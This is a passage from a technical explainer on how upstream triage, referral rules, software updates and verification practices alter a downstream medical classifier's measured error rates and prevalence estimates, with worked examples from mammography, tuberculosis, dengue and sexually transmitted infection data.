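Suppose 10% of cases are positive and both models' scores are normally distributed within each class, with a standard deviation of 1. The mean score is 1.5 for positives and 0 for negatives, and both models use a cut-off of 1. On unfiltered cases, each model has a sensitivity of 69%, a false-positive rate of 16% and an AUC of about 0.86.

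Suppose also that the two scores have a correlation of 0.6 within each class. A positive case then exceeds both cut-offs with probability 0.562, and a negative case with probability 0.073. For 10,000 cases, this gives:

| | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Passed on by the upstream model | 691 | 1,428 |
| Also flagged by the second model | 562 | 653 |

The intake prevalence is 691 / 2,119, or about 33%. The second model's sensitivity rises to 562 / 691, or 81%, and its false-positive rate to 653 / 1,428, or 46%. By the covariance formula used for the swab and the X-ray, the shared signal raises sensitivity by 0.084 / 0.691, or 12 percentage points, and the false-positive rate by 0.047 / 0.159, or 30 points.

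The second model also separates the classes less well. Among cases that pass the filter, its mean score is 1.81 for positives and 0.92 for negatives, so the gap between the means shrinks from 1.5 to 0.89. Its AUC falls to about 0.76, although the model gives each case the same score as before.

The second model flags 1,215 of the 2,119 cases, or 57.3%. With the old error rates, the adjusted count is

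θ = (0.573 − 0.159) / (0.691 − 0.159) ≈ 0.78

or 78%, when the true share is 33%. If the scores had no correlation within each class, the second model would flag 478 positives and 227 negatives, a flag rate of 33.3%. The adjusted count would then be 33%, which is right.

The next table varies only the correlation. The upstream model passes on the same numbers of positives and negatives in every row, so the true intake prevalence is always 33%.

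| Correlation within each class | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Flag rate | Adjusted count with old rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 16% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 24% | 40% | 45% |
| 0.4 | 77% | 34% | 48% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 81% | 46% | 57% | 78% |
| 0.8 | 87% | 62% | 70% | 101% |

The within-class correlation of the two scores is therefore the quantity to measure, because the upstream model's accuracy and the number of cases it removes are not enough to determine how far the adjusted count will be off.

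To measure the correlation between the two models' scores, a deployer needs labelled cases that both models scored before any filtering, and should calculate the correlation separately for each class. Pooling the classes raises the correlation because both models score positives higher. In a validation set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, the pooled correlation is 0.36 even when the within-class correlation is zero. Measuring after the filter lowers the correlation because the filter has removed most of the variation in the upstream score. In the main example, the correlation among negatives that got through is only 0.32, about half the true value of 0.6.

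Real scores are rarely exactly normally distributed, and two pairs of models whose scores have the same correlation can differ in how often they agree near the cut-off. The deployer should therefore also count how often both models flag the same case at the cut-offs in use.

The workflow may still be good if its monitor is misleading. The filter reduces false alarms from 1,428 to 653 per 10,000 cases, but it also reduces how many of the 1,000 positives are found, from 691 to 562. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful a missed case is, which the adjusted count does not measure.

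### What a second model would receive in the MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in southwest Sweden used software called Transpara to decide how many radiologists would read each examination. Transpara scored examinations from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without the software.

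*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) covers 105,915 women. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, and the AI group required 44% fewer readings. According to a summary by the clinical reference service Epocrates, the final results showed a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and a specificity of 98.5% in both groups.

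An earlier report on the first 80,000 women gives results by score. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, found the following in the AI group:

| Transpara score | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

If a hospital applied a second model to the double-read examinations, the model would receive 2,875 examinations with a cancer prevalence of 7.2%, about twelve times that of the whole AI group. It would receive 85% of the cancers that radiologists found but only about 7% of the other examinations. That 7% would be the cancer-free mammograms with the most suspicious scores, so the model's false-positive rate would probably be higher than the rate measured before triage.

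The trial ran no second model there, but Norwegian data allow a rough test with radiologists as the second classifier. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Transpara, the trial's 1.7 and the newer 2.1, on 117,709 stored examinations that pairs of radiologists had already read without AI. In the table, "cancers" means the 737 that screening found plus 200 that doctors diagnosed later, generally within two years. The rates are calculated from the published counts.

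| | All examinations | Score 10, version 1.7 | Score 10, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 117,709 | 11,963 | 12,605 |
| Cancers | 937 | 732 | 778 |
| Prevalence | 0.8% | 6.1% | 6.2% |
| Radiologists' sensitivity | 79% | 88% | 89% |
| Radiologists' false-positive rate | 2.6% | 6.9% | 8.1% |

Both error rates move in the direction the calculation predicts. The columns differ only in which examinations they include, because the radiologists' decisions were the same throughout. With version 1.7 as the filter, the radiologists would recall 11.8% of the women for further tests. Adjusting that figure with their error rates on all examinations gives an estimated prevalence of 12.1%, about twice the true 6.1%.

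Some of the later cancers were probably not visible at screening, so these figures understate how well the radiologists read the images. A second AI model might also agree with Transpara more closely than radiologists do, particularly if its developers trained it on similar data. The adjusted count would then be less accurate.

A hospital might instead use a second model to check the cases below the cut-off. That model would receive cancers that the upstream model had scored too low, so its sensitivity would fall. Of the Norwegian cancers with a version 1.7 score of 1 to 9, the radiologists had found only 46%. In the example with normal scores, the second model would detect 42% of the positives below the cut-off. Its adjusted count would be about minus 8%, although the true prevalence among those cases is 4%.

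### Removing the easy normals

Some upstream models aim only to remove cases that are almost certainly normal. *The Impact of Dense Breasts on the Stage of Breast Cancer*, a review of breast screening, describes one such system for three-dimensional mammograms that could cut radiologists' workload by almost 40%. Such a filter looks harmless to the team downstream because nearly all positive cases still reach them.

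The negatives do change, however. In the first MASAI report, examinations with scores of 1 to 7 made up 77% of those scored but contained only six of the 244 cancers that radiologists found. In the Norwegian data, dropping examinations with these scores would raise the radiologists' false-positive rate from 2.6% to about 4.9%, but their sensitivity only from 79% to 84%.

In the example with normal scores, if the upstream cut-off is 0 and the correlation is still 0.6, 93% of positives and half of negatives get through. The second model's sensitivity rises from 69% to 73%, and its false-positive rate from 16% to 27%. The adjusted count then gives an estimated intake prevalence of 36%, when the true figure is 17%.

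With the filter in place, the second model raises fewer false alarms, 1,230 per 10,000 original cases compared with 1,428 before. Its false-positive rate rises because the filter removed thousands of negatives that rarely caused a false alarm. A hospital could mistake the higher rate for a deterioration in the model unless it also tracks the number of false alarms per original case.

### Updates and cut-off changes that nobody announces

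A downstream team can avoid the first error by measuring its model's error rates on the filtered intake, but the new rates are valid only for the filter in use at the time. Suppose the team in the main example does this with the upstream cut-off at 1, and the upstream team later moves the cut-off without telling anyone.

| Upstream cut-off | Share of all cases passed on | True intake prevalence | Flag rate | Adjusted count with rates measured at cut-off 1 |
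|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | 23% | 45% | −2% |
| 1.0 | 21% | 33% | 57% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 11% | 45% | 71% | 71% |

Here the adjusted count moves in the right direction but much too far. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 produces an impossible figure, so the team may notice the error. A smaller reduction in the cut-off would produce a believable figure between −2% and 33%, which the team could mistake for a real fall in disease.

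A software update can have the same effect even if the cut-off does not change. Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, ran three versions of CAD4TB on X-rays from 9,912 people in the rural South African programme described earlier. The AUCs were similar, between 0.78 and 0.80. But at a cut-off of 40, 27.0% of people would have been sent for a sputum test with version 5, 45.9% with version 6 and 10.3% with version 7. Known tuberculosis cases would have made up about 3%, 2% and 6% of those sent, respectively. Fehr and colleagues write that manufacturers do not disclose what changed between versions because they regard it as proprietary.

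Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, found a similar problem with another product. They used X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, of whom 280 had a positive sputum test. With the cut-off fixed at 0.217, the newer version flagged 270 of the positives, up from 253, and 1,868 people with a negative test, up from 1,315. A programme that upgraded and kept its cut-off would have needed 36% more sputum tests, and the share of positives among the people it tested would have fallen from 16% to 13%. Most people in the study were sent for the sputum test because a radiologist considered their X-ray abnormal, so the increase could differ in ordinary screening.

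Raising the newer version's cut-off to 0.480 brought its sensitivity back to 90.4% and its specificity to 43.2%, close to the old 45.8%. This restores the size of the intake and roughly its prevalence, but those who get through may not be the same people.

Of the 200 cancers diagnosed after screening in the Norwegian mammograms, version 1.7 gave 90 a score of 10 and version 2.1 gave 89, but only 66 received a 10 from both. A second model that received only cases scored 10 would have received nearly the same number of these cancers from either version, but about a quarter of them would have been different cases.

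The update also changed which negatives scored 10. Suppose a team measured the radiologists' error rates on examinations that scored 10 with version 1.7, and the hospital then switched to version 2.1. Among examinations that scored 10, the recall rate would rise from 11.8% to 13.1% and the adjusted count from 6.1% to 7.7%, while true prevalence would rise only from 6.1% to 6.2%. A monitor would show about a quarter more cancer even though the women, images and radiologists' decisions were identical.

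The upstream team sometimes has good reason to move the cut-off. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when a British team ran Google's mammography system at 12 screening sites without letting it affect care, they found a distribution shift that required a new threshold. Such a correction makes sense for the upstream model but changes which cases reach any model behind it. If the upstream team sent notice of the change, the downstream team would at least know to check its own model.

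A percentile rule, such as forwarding the top 10% of scores each month, needs particular care because its cut-off moves to keep the workload constant. In an epidemic, more people have high scores, so the cut-off rises and selection changes even though nobody has edited a setting.

### When a clinician can overrule the model

In many workflows, a clinician makes the triage decision with advice from the upstream model. Selection then depends partly on what the clinician notices, so the deployer cannot tell from the model's cut-off alone who will reach the classifier.

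MASAI illustrates how large the clinician's contribution can be. The software marked roughly the top 1% of examinations as extra high risk, and the trial told radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. Lång and colleagues report that radiologists recalled only 189 of the first 490, and that 136 of those recalled had cancer. The proportion with cancer would therefore be 28% for a second model applied to all 490 examinations, but 72% for one applied only to the women recalled.

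*Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* reports a test of a model in this later position. The AI scored suspicious areas in 2,257 mammography examinations, all from women whom radiologists had already recalled. At a cut-off of 1 on a scale from 0 to 95, it found 91.1% of the malignant areas but gave a false positive in 62.0% of the women. Such a high figure is plausible after radiologists have removed the normal cases that are easy to recognise, but the very low cut-off also contributes. Without results from unselected women, there is no way to separate the two causes.

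A clinician's habits can change while the software stays fixed. In MASAI, the AI group found 20% more cancers than the control group in the first report and 29% more in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have become used to the software and come to trust it more. The recall rate for the extra-high-risk group barely changed between the two reports, from 38.6% to 38.9%, which gives this explanation little support. Trust could still have affected how radiologists handled other scores.

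Some designs let the upstream model add cases but not remove them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study in which a high AI score sent an examination to a consensus meeting even if both radiologists had passed it. A second model used at that meeting would receive cases flagged by radiologists and cases flagged only by the software. Changing the software's threshold would directly affect only the size of the second group, so a deployer would want to record which route each case took.

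### Symptom checkers and chatbots

If a person asks a symptom checker or a chatbot whether to see a doctor, and the answer affects what they do, the tool helps determine who reaches the classifier. This is true even though the tool is outside the hospital and its developers may not know about the classifier. It differs from hospital triage because people can ignore the advice and many never ask for it.

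Suppose 40% of the infected people who come to a clinic have severe symptoms and 60% have mild ones. The clinic's classifier finds 90% of the severe cases and 60% of the mild ones, so its overall sensitivity is 72%. Half of the people with mild symptoms then start consulting a chatbot that tells them to stay at home, and 80% of that half follow the advice. The clinic loses 40% of its mild cases, and the classifier's sensitivity rises to 76%. If everyone with mild symptoms used the chatbot, sensitivity would rise to 83%.

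The change would probably be gradual, because people adopt such tools at different times. It could be more abrupt if an update to a popular chatbot made its advice more cautious for all users at once. More cautious advice would bring in more mild cases and more worried people without the disease, so both classes would change.

The hospital has no upstream log in this case. It could ask arriving patients whether they had used a chatbot and what it advised, but it would miss the people who stayed at home. A survey of the local population could include them. Patients may also describe their symptoms differently after answering a chatbot's questions. If the classifier uses reported symptoms, this would change its inputs even for people who would have come anyway, which is a change in measurement rather than selection.

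### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

An upstream model can affect a later one without removing any patients from the later model's intake. If doctors act on the upstream model's prediction that a patient is likely to die and prevent the death, the patient stays in the data with a different outcome.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), using 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often doctors acted on a prediction and how well the treatment worked. They then compared the models' specificity, with each model's cut-off set to give 90% sensitivity.

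In the first scenario, the hospital used a model that predicted death and retrained it once on the resulting records, after which the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity. In the second, the hospital was already using a model that predicted acute kidney injury when developers built the mortality model, which lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. In the third, both models ran at once, and each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

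The mechanism is that at-risk patients avoid the bad outcome and their records capture this, according to a study caption published by the news service Newswise. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die without extra treatment, and a model flags 80 of them along with 120 others. Its sensitivity is 80% and its false-positive rate is 13.3%. If treatment saves half of the 80, 60 patients die, 40 of whom the model flagged. Measured against these outcomes, its sensitivity falls to 67% and its false-positive rate rises to 17%.

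Nobody entered or left the intake, and the model still flags 200 patients. Adjusting that count with the old rates still gives 10%, the share who would have died without treatment, but only 6% actually died. The inputs within each class have changed because 40 people with high-risk inputs moved from one class to the other. A filter, by contrast, removes people from the intake without changing the true class of those who remain.

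After a change in selection, developers can safely retrain the second model on a representative labelled sample of the new intake, and it will learn the right relation between inputs and outcomes for those cases. Retraining is riskier after an effective intervention, because patients with high-risk inputs then often survive. The retrained model may give such patients lower scores, although they survived because an earlier score led to treatment.

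The simulation covered only yes-or-no predictions from tabular intensive-care records, and Vaid and colleagues note that hospitals rarely know in advance how well the treatment will work or how often doctors will follow a model. Some evidence suggests that real effects can be large. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied 9,938 inpatients at one American hospital. A programme that responded to a model's warnings was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point lower risk of an emergency team call, transfer to intensive care or cardiopulmonary arrest. The study was observational, so the programme may not have caused the whole difference.

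An intervention can also change which patients reach a model elsewhere. If the programme prevents some transfers to intensive care, an intensive-care model no longer receives the patients whom early treatment helped, and those who do arrive may be the ones who responded poorly to it. To distinguish this from a change in outcomes among the same patients, a hospital needs a record of who received a warning and what staff did about it. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports the simulation study's recommendation to track how and when predictions influence decisions, because most of the proposed remedies depend on that information.

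## Telling a change in selection from a change in disease or in labelling

A hospital's classifier may flag more patients because a disease has become more common or because a selection step now sends it different people. The hospital may also have changed which patients' true outcomes it learns. This changes the measured error rates used to estimate prevalence from the flag rate, but not the flag rate among all patients. On a dashboard that counts only patients with known outcomes, the flag rate changes too.

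| Event | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| More disease | The class shares in the population | The inputs within each class of the population, the selection probability π(x, y), and the rule for recording outcomes |
| Changed selection | π(x, y) | The population and the rule for recording outcomes |
| Changed recording | Whose true outcome the hospital learns | The population and π(x, y), and so the whole intake |

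If only the amount of disease changes, the selection formula implies that each class in the intake has the same distribution of inputs as before, so label shift holds. Real epidemics only approximate this. *Improving local prevalence estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a causal debiasing framework* (Nicholson, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) points out that when infections are rising steeply, most people who would test positive by PCR caught the virus recently. If a classifier works better or worse early in an infection, its sensitivity could therefore change during a wave even if the testing rule stays the same.

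### A dengue outbreak with selection held fixed

Doctors often mistake dengue, a viral infection spread by mosquitoes, for other fevers. Evans and G'Sell (2021), in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, studied how quickly a classifier's output would reveal an outbreak, using records of 5,720 feverish patients aged 15 or younger from three Vietnamese hospitals. Of these patients, 30% had dengue. To get a realistic figure for the share of such patients who would have dengue during an outbreak, they assumed that one person in 10,000 has dengue in normal times and that an outbreak multiplies this by five.

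The calculation is easiest in odds. The odds of dengue in the intake equal the odds in the population multiplied by π(1) / π(0), the ratio of the average selection probabilities in the two classes. For a rare disease, multiplying the prevalence by five multiplies the odds by almost exactly five. The intake odds therefore rise from 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43, to 2.14, and the share with dengue becomes 2.14 / 3.14, or 68%, the figure that Evans and G'Sell use.

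The step from 0.43 to 2.14 is valid only if π(1) / π(0) stays the same during the outbreak. In normal times the ratio is 0.43 / 0.0001, or about 4,300. It is so large because nearly everyone without dengue has no fever and no reason to be in the hospital. A small change in how often people in that huge group go to the hospital could change the ratio a great deal. News of an outbreak might well bring in parents who would otherwise have waited for a child's fever to pass.

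The table follows a hospital that normally sees 1,000 feverish patients in a given period.

| What happens | Dengue | Other fevers | Total | Share with dengue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 30% |
| Five times as much dengue | 1,500 | 700 | 2,200 | 68% |
| The same outbreak, and alarm doubles attendance for other fevers | 1,500 | 1,400 | 2,900 | 52% |
| Alarm without an outbreak | 300 | 1,400 | 1,700 | 18% |
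| No outbreak, but a check at the door turns away four in five patients with other fevers | 300 | 140 | 440 | 68% |

If the alarmed newcomers resemble the usual patients with other fevers, label shift still holds and the adjusted count correctly gives 52%. But people who come because they are worried are probably less ill. At one of the cut-offs that Evans and G'Sell tested, the dengue classifier has a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 18%. If it flags only 6% of the newcomers, it flags 1,218 of the 2,900 patients, or 42%, and the adjusted count is (0.42 − 0.18) / (0.70 − 0.18), or 46%. If there were alarm but no outbreak, the adjusted count would be 8% when the true share is 18%.

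The change in the last row of the table is harder to tell from an outbreak. Suppose that, among patients with dengue and among those without it, passing the check at the door does not depend on the classifier's inputs. The 440 patients then have the same mix of inputs as the 2,200 in the outbreak, so no method using only the inputs can separate the two cases. This does not matter for an individual patient, because the chance of dengue at given inputs is the same in both cases, but a health department needs to know which it is when deciding whether to spray for mosquitoes.

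### What an alarm means

Evans and G'Sell detect the change with a running score. Let A(x) be the classifier's predicted chance of dengue for a patient, measured before the outbreak. Under label shift, the patient's inputs are more likely after a rise from 30% to 68% than before it by the factor

λ(x) = 0.46 + 1.81 A(x)

The factor λ(x) is above 1 for anyone whose predicted chance of dengue is above 30%. For each new patient, the method takes the running score, raises it to 1 if it is below 1, and multiplies it by λ(x). An alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold. With the threshold set to give one false alarm per 500 patients on average, the method detected an abrupt outbreak after about 26 patients. Knowing every patient's true dengue status would have cut that to about 12.

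The team simulated the outbreak by resampling real patients, which guarantees label shift. They also tried artificial data in which label shift doesn't hold. Before the change, two inputs averaged 0 for negatives and 1.5 for positives, and 40% of cases were positive. When only the positive share changed, rising to 70%, the alarm took 29 cases to sound. When the averages also moved to 1 for negatives and 0.5 for positives, it took 541 cases, longer than the usual wait for a false alarm. A method with weaker assumptions took 177. Few selection changes would reverse the order of the classes like this, but a milder one could still delay the alarm during a real outbreak. A selection change could also set off the alarm when the amount of disease was constant.

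### More testing or more disease

Epidemiologists face the same problem with case counts. Reported gonorrhoea rates in the United States rose by 75% between 2009 and 2017, mostly among men. Over the same period, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) increasingly urged frequent screening of men who have sex with men. In 2014 it recommended a test every six months for people taking PrEP, a drug that prevents HIV infection, and in 2017 it changed this to every three months. *More testing or more disease?* (Young, Willis and colleagues, 2019) sets out what information is needed to divide such a rise between the two causes.

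Health records give the share of the population that takes a test, the share of those tests that are positive, and so the share of the population with a positive test. If the test is perfect, as Young and colleagues assume for simplicity, the last of these is a product:

share with a positive test = π(1) × prevalence

Here π(1) is the chance that an infected person takes a test. A 75% rise could mean that π(1) went from 40% to 70% while prevalence stayed the same. It could also mean that prevalence rose by 75% with the same testing, or some mixture of the two.

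Young and colleagues define prevalence as a counterfactual, the share of people who would have tested positive if everybody had taken a test. To calculate it from records, they need three assumptions:

- **Conditional exchangeability:** among people with the same recorded characteristics, such as age, symptoms and PrEP use, those who took a test are as likely to be infected as those who did not.
- **Positivity:** people with every combination of those characteristics have some chance of taking a test.
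- **Consistency:** the result of a test somebody actually took is the one they would have had if everybody had been tested. This would fail if, for example, testing changed people's behaviour and so their risk within the period.

The estimate is then the positive share among tested people in each group, averaged with each group's weight in the whole population.

In a hypothetical population of 10,000 men, 1,000 take PrEP. In the first year, 600 of the PrEP users get tested and 60 are positive, while 900 of the other 9,000 men get tested and 18 are positive. The estimated prevalence is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2%, or 2.8%. The next year, after a new recommendation, 900 PrEP users get tested and 90 are positive, while the numbers for the other men stay the same. Cases have risen from 78 to 108, and the positive share of all tests from 5.2% to 6.0%. The estimated prevalence is still 2.8%, which is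 correct because the whole rise came from more testing.

It is correct only if the assumptions hold. If the 900 other men came because of unrecorded symptoms, and only 0.5% of the 8,100 who stayed away were infected, the true prevalence would be 1.6%. If infection among those 8,100 later tripled, prevalence would reach 2.4% and the records would look the same as before. Exchangeability cannot be checked, because that would require test results for people who were never tested. Records can reveal that a group went untested only if someone recorded what defines the group. Consistency is a reasonable assumption over a few days but a weaker one over a year.

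A deployer who wants to use the classifier's flags in place of test results would also need the classifier's error rates to calculate the product above. A change in selection may have altered those rates too.

### When the hospital checks flagged patients more often

Selective labelling means that a hospital records true outcomes for only a non-random subset of patients, usually because the definitive test is expensive or unpleasant. Doctors have often recommended a prostate biopsy only to men whose blood level of prostate-specific antigen exceeds a threshold such as 4 nanograms per millilitre, so they learn little about cancer in men below it. Statisticians call the resulting error verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published the standard analysis in 1983.

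*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) illustrates this bias with an example of 1,000 people, 100 of whom are ill, and a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The hospital verifies the disease status of everyone who tests positive and one in ten of those who test negative.

| | All 1,000 people | People with a verified outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Ill, not flagged | 20 | 2 |
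| Not ill, flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Not ill, not flagged | 810 | 81 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 98% |
| Specificity | 90% | 47% |
| Share of flagged people who are ill | 47% | 47% |

The classifier and its intake are the same in both columns, but a dashboard built on verified patients would show a flag rate of 67% instead of the real 17%, and 32% of people ill instead of 10%. Combining the real flag rate with the error rates from the right-hand column gives an adjusted count of about minus 79%. If the hospital later verified half of the unflagged patients, measured sensitivity would drop from 98% to 89%, and the deployer might look for a fault in the model or a change in the intake.

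The hospital here uses only the flag to decide whom to verify, so verification is selection on the inputs alone and doesn't bias the estimated share of flagged people who are ill. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, that estimate can be biased if doctors also use other information about the patient to make this decision.

Begg and Greenes's correction relies on the same property. Of the 83 verified people whom the test did not flag, two were ill. Applying that share to all 830 unflagged people gives 20 ill, and sensitivity returns to 80 / 100. But the correction depends on just two patients. The simulation study *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* concerns this situation, in which there are few false negatives.

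The correction can change an estimate substantially. Alonzo describes a study of 487 people who came to an emergency room with chest pain and had a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the heart under exertion. Only 78 went on to coronary angiography, the definitive test for narrowed arteries. They included 62.5% of the people with a positive echocardiogram and 6.9% of those with a negative one. Among the 78, the echocardiogram had a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 65%. After correction, these were 24% and 94%.

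The corrected sensitivity may be too low. Fifteen of the 28 verified patients with a negative echocardiogram had the disease, and the correction assumes the same rate in the 379 unverified ones. But doctors presumably sent the 28 for an invasive test because something else about them was worrying. Sensitivity would be 83% if all the unverified positives and none of the unverified negatives had the disease, and 10% if all the unverified negatives and none of the unverified positives had it. No way of filling in the missing diagnoses produces both the uncorrected sensitivity of 74% and the uncorrected specificity of 65%.

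Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found it in 54% of them. A hospital can also introduce a related error by using different definitive tests for different patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a lung-scan study in which 57 of 131 people with normal or nearly normal scans had an angiogram. For the other 74, the researchers relied on follow-up to rule out a blood clot. A change in the proportion of patients who get each test can then change the recorded prevalence, even if every patient has a recorded outcome.

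### Counting tests and verified outcomes

Of the two hospitals with 68% dengue, one saw 2,200 patients and the other 440. Patient volume is the easiest external fact to collect. If selection stays fixed, a fivefold outbreak must bring in more patients, so a fall in intake rules out the outbreak as the whole explanation. A deployer should also track how often outcomes are verified, separately for flagged and unflagged patients. If both rates are steady, a change in how often the hospital checks flagged patients cannot be responsible, although doctors may still be choosing different patients to check within each group.

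Comparing positive results with test volumes also helps avoid overinterpreting a change in the number of positives. *Primary care screening for sexually transmitted infections in the United States* reports that, in a large set of American primary-care records, positive chlamydia tests fell from 1,715 in 2019 to 699 in 2021. The number of tests fell by about the same proportion, from 110,294 to 45,686, so 1.5% were positive in both years. A random cut in testing would produce this pattern. But the annual share combined two opposite changes. From April to December, the share was 1.4% in 2019 and 1.6% in 2021, while in the first quarter it was lower in 2021 than in 2019.

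Sometimes testing and the positive share rise together. *Demographic, Behavioral, and Clinical Characteristics of Persons Seeking Care* reports that 14 American clinics for sexually transmitted diseases screened 55.0% of attending men who have sex with men for rectal gonorrhoea in 2010 and 58.4% in 2018. The positive share of those screened rose from 13.3% to 17.1%. Extending screening to men at lower risk would have lowered the positive share, so the figures count against that as the explanation for the rise. They do not prove that infection increased, because the clinics may have become better at choosing whom to screen. Without any assumption about the unscreened men, the share of attending men who were infected could have been from about 7% to 52% in 2010 and from 10% to 52% in 2018.

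### Why people came for a test

Counts by reason for testing can help distinguish a change in selection from a change in disease or labelling. England's chlamydia screening programme publishes counts of tests and diagnoses but does not separate people with symptoms from those who came for a routine check. Analysts have often used the type of clinic as a proxy for the reason for testing. Lewis and White (2020), in *Understanding Relationships Between Chlamydial Infection, Symptoms, and Testing Behavior*, checked this proxy against Natsal-3, a national survey that asked people why and where they had last been tested.

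Clinic type is a poor proxy for symptomatic testing in women. Among men aged 16 to 24, symptoms prompted 9% of tests in sexual health clinics and 2% elsewhere, but among women they prompted 4% in both settings. A monitor that used clinic type to track symptomatic testing would miss a change in women's reasons for getting tested.

Natsal-3 also tested urine samples from some participants, whether or not they had sought a test. In almost every group, the positive share among people who came for a routine check was similar to or lower than the prevalence in those samples. Infected people were therefore no more likely than others to go for a routine check, and most of the excess in the overall positive share came from tests done for other reasons, such as symptoms or an infected partner. For this disease and age group, a change in the positive share of routine checks is much better evidence of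 a change in infection than a change in the positive share of all tests. However, the surveys' error margins overlap widely, and people reported their own test results.

The reasons people were tested are occasionally enough to tell these changes apart. Urethral gonorrhoea almost always causes symptoms in men, so most infected men have a reason to seek treatment whatever the screening advice. More screening is therefore very unlikely to explain a large rise in these cases.

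A change in selection can cause a change in disease after some months, because testing leads to treatment. In Lewis and White's model, men with one new partner in the past year caught chlamydia at about the same rate as men with none, but they were screened more often and had a lower prevalence. A monitor may have to account for both changes.

### A random survey and the dates of rule changes

A survey that tests people at random avoids almost all selection. *A Bayesian model for repeated cross-sectional epidemic prevalence survey data* reports that REACT-1, a survey of this kind in England during the pandemic, collected 2.5 million swabs between May 2020 and March 2022. Nicholson and colleagues combined REACT-1 data with routine test results to estimate how selective the routine testing was. Their measure, δ, is the natural logarithm of an odds ratio, which is the odds that an infected person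 takes a test divided by the odds that an uninfected person does. If δ is 3, the odds are about 20 times as high for infected people.

δ, a measure of how selective testing is, was estimated over time for each of nine regions and used to correct the share of positive tests in each local authority. In three survey rounds between November 2020 and February 2021, the corrected figures differed from the survey's by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. A rising share of positive tests with a steady δ indicates more infection, while a rising δ indicates more selective testing.

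Label shift may not hold even if δ is steady, because δ does not depend on which infected people come. For example, a rule that replaced severe cases with an equal number of mild ones would leave δ unchanged. A survey can show that disease did not increase, but it can show that the classifier's error rates are unchanged only if someone also runs the classifier on the participants.

Few deployers have a randomised prevalence survey, and those who do may find its samples too small for precise local estimates. REACT tested between 248 and 2,387 people per local authority in the rounds that Nicholson and colleagues compared. At a prevalence of 1%, a sample of 500 would contain about five infected people. *Integrating wastewater and randomised prevalence survey data for national COVID surveillance* combines survey data with measurements from sewage, which do not depend on who decides to take a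 test.

Recording the dates when testing and referral rules change takes very little effort and can help distinguish a change in selection from a change in disease. Evans and G'Sell expect real changes in prevalence to be gradual, whereas a new referral form or testing rule takes effect on a particular day. If the flag rate began to climb two weeks before a new rule, the rule did not start the climb. In Taiwan, for example, the omicron wave was already under way when the testing policy changed. A jump on the day of the change is harder to interpret if the authorities acted because of an outbreak. Hospitals that adopt the same rule in different months provide a better comparison, because a jump that occurs at each hospital when it adopts the rule is unlikely to be a wave of disease.

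## Predicting the violation from knowledge of the workflow

Hospital staff often hear about a new referral rule weeks before it affects the classifier's output. Suppose a manager announces that family doctors will need a positive blood test before they refer a patient. If the team that runs the classifier has an accurate list of the steps that bring people to it, they can work out how its error rates will probably change without waiting for patients referred under the new rule.

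### Listing the selection steps

The team starts with everyone who could have the disease and lists each point at which some of them drop out before reaching the classifier. For a chest X-ray model, people have to feel ill enough to see a doctor, get a referral and turn up for the appointment. A technician may then discard blurred images, and the team lists this step too because breathless patients find it harder to keep still.

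If the known error rates come only from patients with a confirmed diagnosis, the decision about who gets the definitive test is another step to list. In the South African tuberculosis survey, people without symptoms gave sputum only if a doctor thought their X-ray looked abnormal. The survey found more false alarms among people without symptoms, whereas a team that had listed the symptom questions but not this rule would have expected fewer.

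For each step, the team asks three questions:

1. What does the step look at?
2. Does the classifier receive that variable?
3. Among people of the same true class, is the variable related to the classifier's inputs?

The third question is the hardest. For each class, infected and uninfected, the team has to ask whether people with a fever have cloudier lungs than people without one. A ward doctor or radiologist can often answer this when a data scientist cannot.

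The team can use the answers to predict the kind of shift. A change to a lottery causes none, because a lottery selects patients without regard to their characteristics. If the classifier receives the variable used for selection, the team should expect covariate shift. If the classifier does not receive the variable, and the variable is unrelated to the inputs within each class, any shift will be label shift. If it is instead related to the inputs within at least one class, the team should expect both assumptions to fail. This last prediction could be wrong, because covariate shift still holds when the variable adds nothing to what the inputs reveal about the disease, but few variables that doctors use for selection are so uninformative.

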